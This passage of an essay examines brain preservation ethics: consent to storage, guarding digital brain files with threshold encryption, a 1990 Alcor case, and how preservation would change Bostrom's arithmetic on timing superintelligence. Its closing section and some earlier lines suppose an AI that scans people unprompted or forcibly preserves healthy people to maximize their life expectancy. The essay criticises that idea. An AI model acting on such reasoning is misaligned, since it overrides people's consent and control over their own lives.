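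If a rebuilt Ada would be someone else, nobody can owe it to the original Ada to create that person. The custodian might still owe the original Ada whatever it promised her, just as people carry out the wishes of the dead.

### What protects a record from misuse

Neglect is the main danger to a frozen brain, but people can also copy a digital file, and because the original remains, nothing is missing to show that they did. Whoever held Ada's file could question her, put a hundred copies of her to work, or edit her until she enjoyed the work. Her consent to storage permits none of this. If the copies are conscious, such treatment also harms them, whether or not any of them is Ada, so the objection to it doesn't depend on the pattern view.

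A custodian could publish a hash of the file, a short number computed from its contents, so that anyone could detect a change. This would not stop somebody from running an altered copy in private. Encryption gives more protection, particularly if several trustees hold parts of the key. Suppose there are five trustees whose fates are independent, and each has a 20% chance of disappearing over a century and, in a separate calculation, a 20% chance of becoming corrupt.

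| Trustees needed to open the file | Chance that enough of them remain | Chance that enough of them are corrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | Over 99.9% | 67% |
| Any three | 94% | 6% |
| All five | 33% | 0.03% |

Requiring more trustees makes misuse less likely but raises the chance that nobody can ever wake her. Three out of five looks like a reasonable compromise. Even then, whoever decrypted the file to run her might be able to keep a copy.

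None of this would restrain an AI that had scanned Ada itself, because it would have had the unencrypted file from the start.

### Storing someone who never agreed

In 1990 Alcor froze a woman whose will, it later turned out, said she did not want to be frozen. Perry reports that her husband, who believed in cryonics, argued in the California courts that she had revoked the will. He lost, and in 1994 a court order sent her body for burial.

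One argument for the husband's position is that storage keeps open a choice that burial ends. If he was right about the will, burial would be a mistake nobody could correct. But doctors let a competent adult refuse a blood transfusion, even though the transfusion would keep far more choices open. If reversibility were enough to justify storage, it would override every refusal. Reviving the woman to ask her wouldn't settle the matter either, because revival was part of what she had refused.

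Some people leave no instructions about storage. Doctors treat unconscious strangers because most people would want treatment. A similar presumption is harder to make for storage because so few people have chosen it, although most of the dead never had a realistic chance to choose. For someone who is certainly about to die and has expressed no view, storage seems better than death if revival would probably be good for her.

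An AI that could have left Ada alive can't use this argument, since she was in no danger of dying until the AI decided to scan her. It would have to show that storage was better than the rest of her life. Greenblatt's way of counting deaths is a little more lenient, because her acceptance on reflection would be enough.

### Waking into a bad future

Storage could also be worse than death if Ada woke up somewhere terrible. Suppose she has a 20% chance of a good revival, worth 100 to her, and a 1% chance of a bad one. The good revival adds 0.2 × 100 = 20 to the expected value of storage, and the bad one outweighs this if it is worse than −2,000 (0.01 × 2,000 = 20). Few ordinary misfortunes are twenty times as bad as a good life is good, but if Ada were uploaded, she might be unable to die and could suffer for much longer than any human life. Someone who takes that possibility seriously can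 reasonably refuse storage even if she thinks revival is likely.

Defenders of preservation often reply that a society that took the trouble to revive strangers would probably be rich and kind, since a cruel one would have little use for them. This is fairly persuasive for frozen bodies, which would need long and expensive repairs, but much less so for files. If anyone could run Ada in a few seconds for almost nothing, some might do it just out of curiosity, for profit or from malice.

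Nectome is willing to follow a client's advance instructions to cremate them if, for example, a malicious AI seems likely to get hold of their remains, according to an essay the company paid for. This lets people decide for themselves which risks to accept. But Nectome's staff would have to recognise the danger while they were still free to act, and a false alarm would lead them to cremate every client whose instructions covered it.

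### Preservation as a reason to wait for superintelligence

In August 2026, a researcher who had helped run the surveys of neuroscientists and doctors argued on LessWrong that brain preservation weakens the case for rushing to build superintelligence. The case for speed is that superintelligence might cure ageing and disease, so a year's delay could lead to more than 60 million deaths. If preservation could keep dying people recoverable during the delay, fewer of them would be permanently lost.

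The philosopher Nick Bostrom has put numbers on the case for speed. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people who are alive now, and compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left without it. If it succeeded, it might hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it immediately would kill everyone with probability *x*, the launch raises life expectancy when

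(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

so *x* must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

Bostrom then adds complications, such as safety research that lowers the risk over time and people who care less about distant years. He finds that moderate delays are usually best. He prefers to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, while safety researchers could study the actual system. He says the analysis doesn't on its own support any particular policy.

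He doesn't consider brain preservation, so the following figures are only an illustration. Suppose that everyone who dies is preserved and has a probability *s* of revival, after which they too can expect 1,400 years. Never launching is then worth 40 + 1,400*s* years, and the break-even risk becomes

1 − 40/1,400 − *s*, or about 97% − *s*.

Each percentage point added to the chance of revival therefore lowers the acceptable risk by one point. With *s* at 25%, close to the doctors' median for a well-preserved patient, the break-even risk falls to 72%. That is a large drop, but anyone who put the risk at 20% would still raise their life expectancy by launching.

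Preservation matters more if the choice is between launching now and launching later. Suppose the risk of launching today is 20%. In a year, about one person in 40 dies, and 80% of them would have survived a launch today, so a year's delay means about 2% of people miss out on a very long life. Waiting is worthwhile only if the risk falls by about two percentage points over that year. If a quarter of those who died could be revived, a fall of about one and a half points would be enough.

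The last two columns of the table compare launching now with waiting ten years while safety research cuts the risk to 5%. At Bostrom's assumed death rate, about 22% of people would die during the wait. The figures assume that a failed launch would destroy preserved people along with everyone else.

| Assumed chance of revival | Break-even risk, if the alternative is never launching | Expected years, launching now at 20% risk | Expected years, launching in ten years at 5% risk |
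|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | 1,120 | 1,045 |
| 10% | 87% | 1,120 | 1,074 |
| 25% | 72% | 1,120 | 1,118 |
| 50% | 47% | 1,120 | 1,192 |

Without preservation, launching now is better than waiting by 75 years. At a 25% chance of revival, the two options are almost equal, and above about 26%, waiting is better. If risk fell more slowly, preservation would have to be more reliable to make waiting the better option.

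Bostrom does consider a similar change, a fall in death rates before launch. He says that if people became confident that age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, it might make sense to launch in 50 years, because that wait would carry less risk of death than a ten-year wait does now. But when he discounts future years at 3%, even a huge drop in mortality lengthens the best pause only modestly, partly because he expects most of the safety gains to come early. Discounting would also reduce the effect of preservation, since revived people get their extra years later. Preservation would still be most useful to the old and the sick, who on Bostrom's account have the most to gain from an early launch.

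The most practical objection is that hardly anyone is preserved, and the chance *s* has to include the chance of being preserved. If one dying person in a hundred were preserved well and a quarter of those could be revived, *s* would be 0.25%, which is too small to matter. The August argument is partly a request for money to preserve more people, and its author has a professional interest in the field.

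Revival might also require superintelligence. If so, *s* is close to zero in a world that never builds it, and preservation supports delaying superintelligence but not permanently banning it. According to the August argument, it is odd to expect AI to have almost unlimited power over biology but think a well-preserved brain is beyond saving. That is a fair reply to people who doubt only the engineering, but it doesn't answer those who think that preservation loses essential information or that the person who woke up would be somebody else.

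It is also unclear whether preservation would slow anyone down. According to the August argument itself, money and power probably motivate the heads of AI companies more than fear of dying does, and the daily deaths are a more palatable reason to give. Preservation might remove that reason without changing their motives.

Other critics reject Bostrom's calculation altogether. The mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. Another critic points to a footnote in which Bostrom allows *x* to stand for the expected share of people who die. A launch that was certain to kill 97% of people and gave the rest 1,400 years would then pass the test, because it would raise the average from 40 years to 42. A reply in the same discussion correctly describes the simple model as showing only when life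 expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable. Neither the 97% nor the 72% therefore measures how much risk a government or company may impose on people. Bostrom also leaves the interests of future generations, who could lose far more than 40 years each, for later work.

### The dying and the healthy

Disturbingly, the same arithmetic could lead an AI that aimed only to maximize life expectancy to store healthy people for their own good. Suppose Ada, with 40 years left, would have a 50% chance of revival if an AI preserved her today under perfect conditions, but only 40% if it waited until she died, because she might die suddenly or develop dementia first. Living on and being preserved later gives her 40 + (0.4 × 1,400), or 600, expected years. Being preserved today gives her 0.5 × 1,400, or 700. Immediate storage gives her more expected years whenever it raises her chance of revival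 by more than 40/1,400, or about three percentage points.

A superintelligence would probably have better options. If it could keep Ada healthy for 1,400 years, storing her would gain her nothing. If it couldn't, it could watch for early signs of dementia and have equipment ready in case she collapsed, which would remove most of the advantage of storing her early. The calculation also counts a year in the distant future as a full substitute for a year of the life she has now. Cohen would deny that, and Ada's six-year-old daughter would have reason to as well.

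A dying patient who chooses preservation gives up very little, and her family would soon have lost her anyway. She can compare providers, attach conditions, or change her mind. A healthy person whom an AI stores by force loses decades of life and any say in whether she wakes, and only that AI can revive her. An AI that offered storage only to dying people who wanted it would be providing roughly the service Alcor does now, with better technology.
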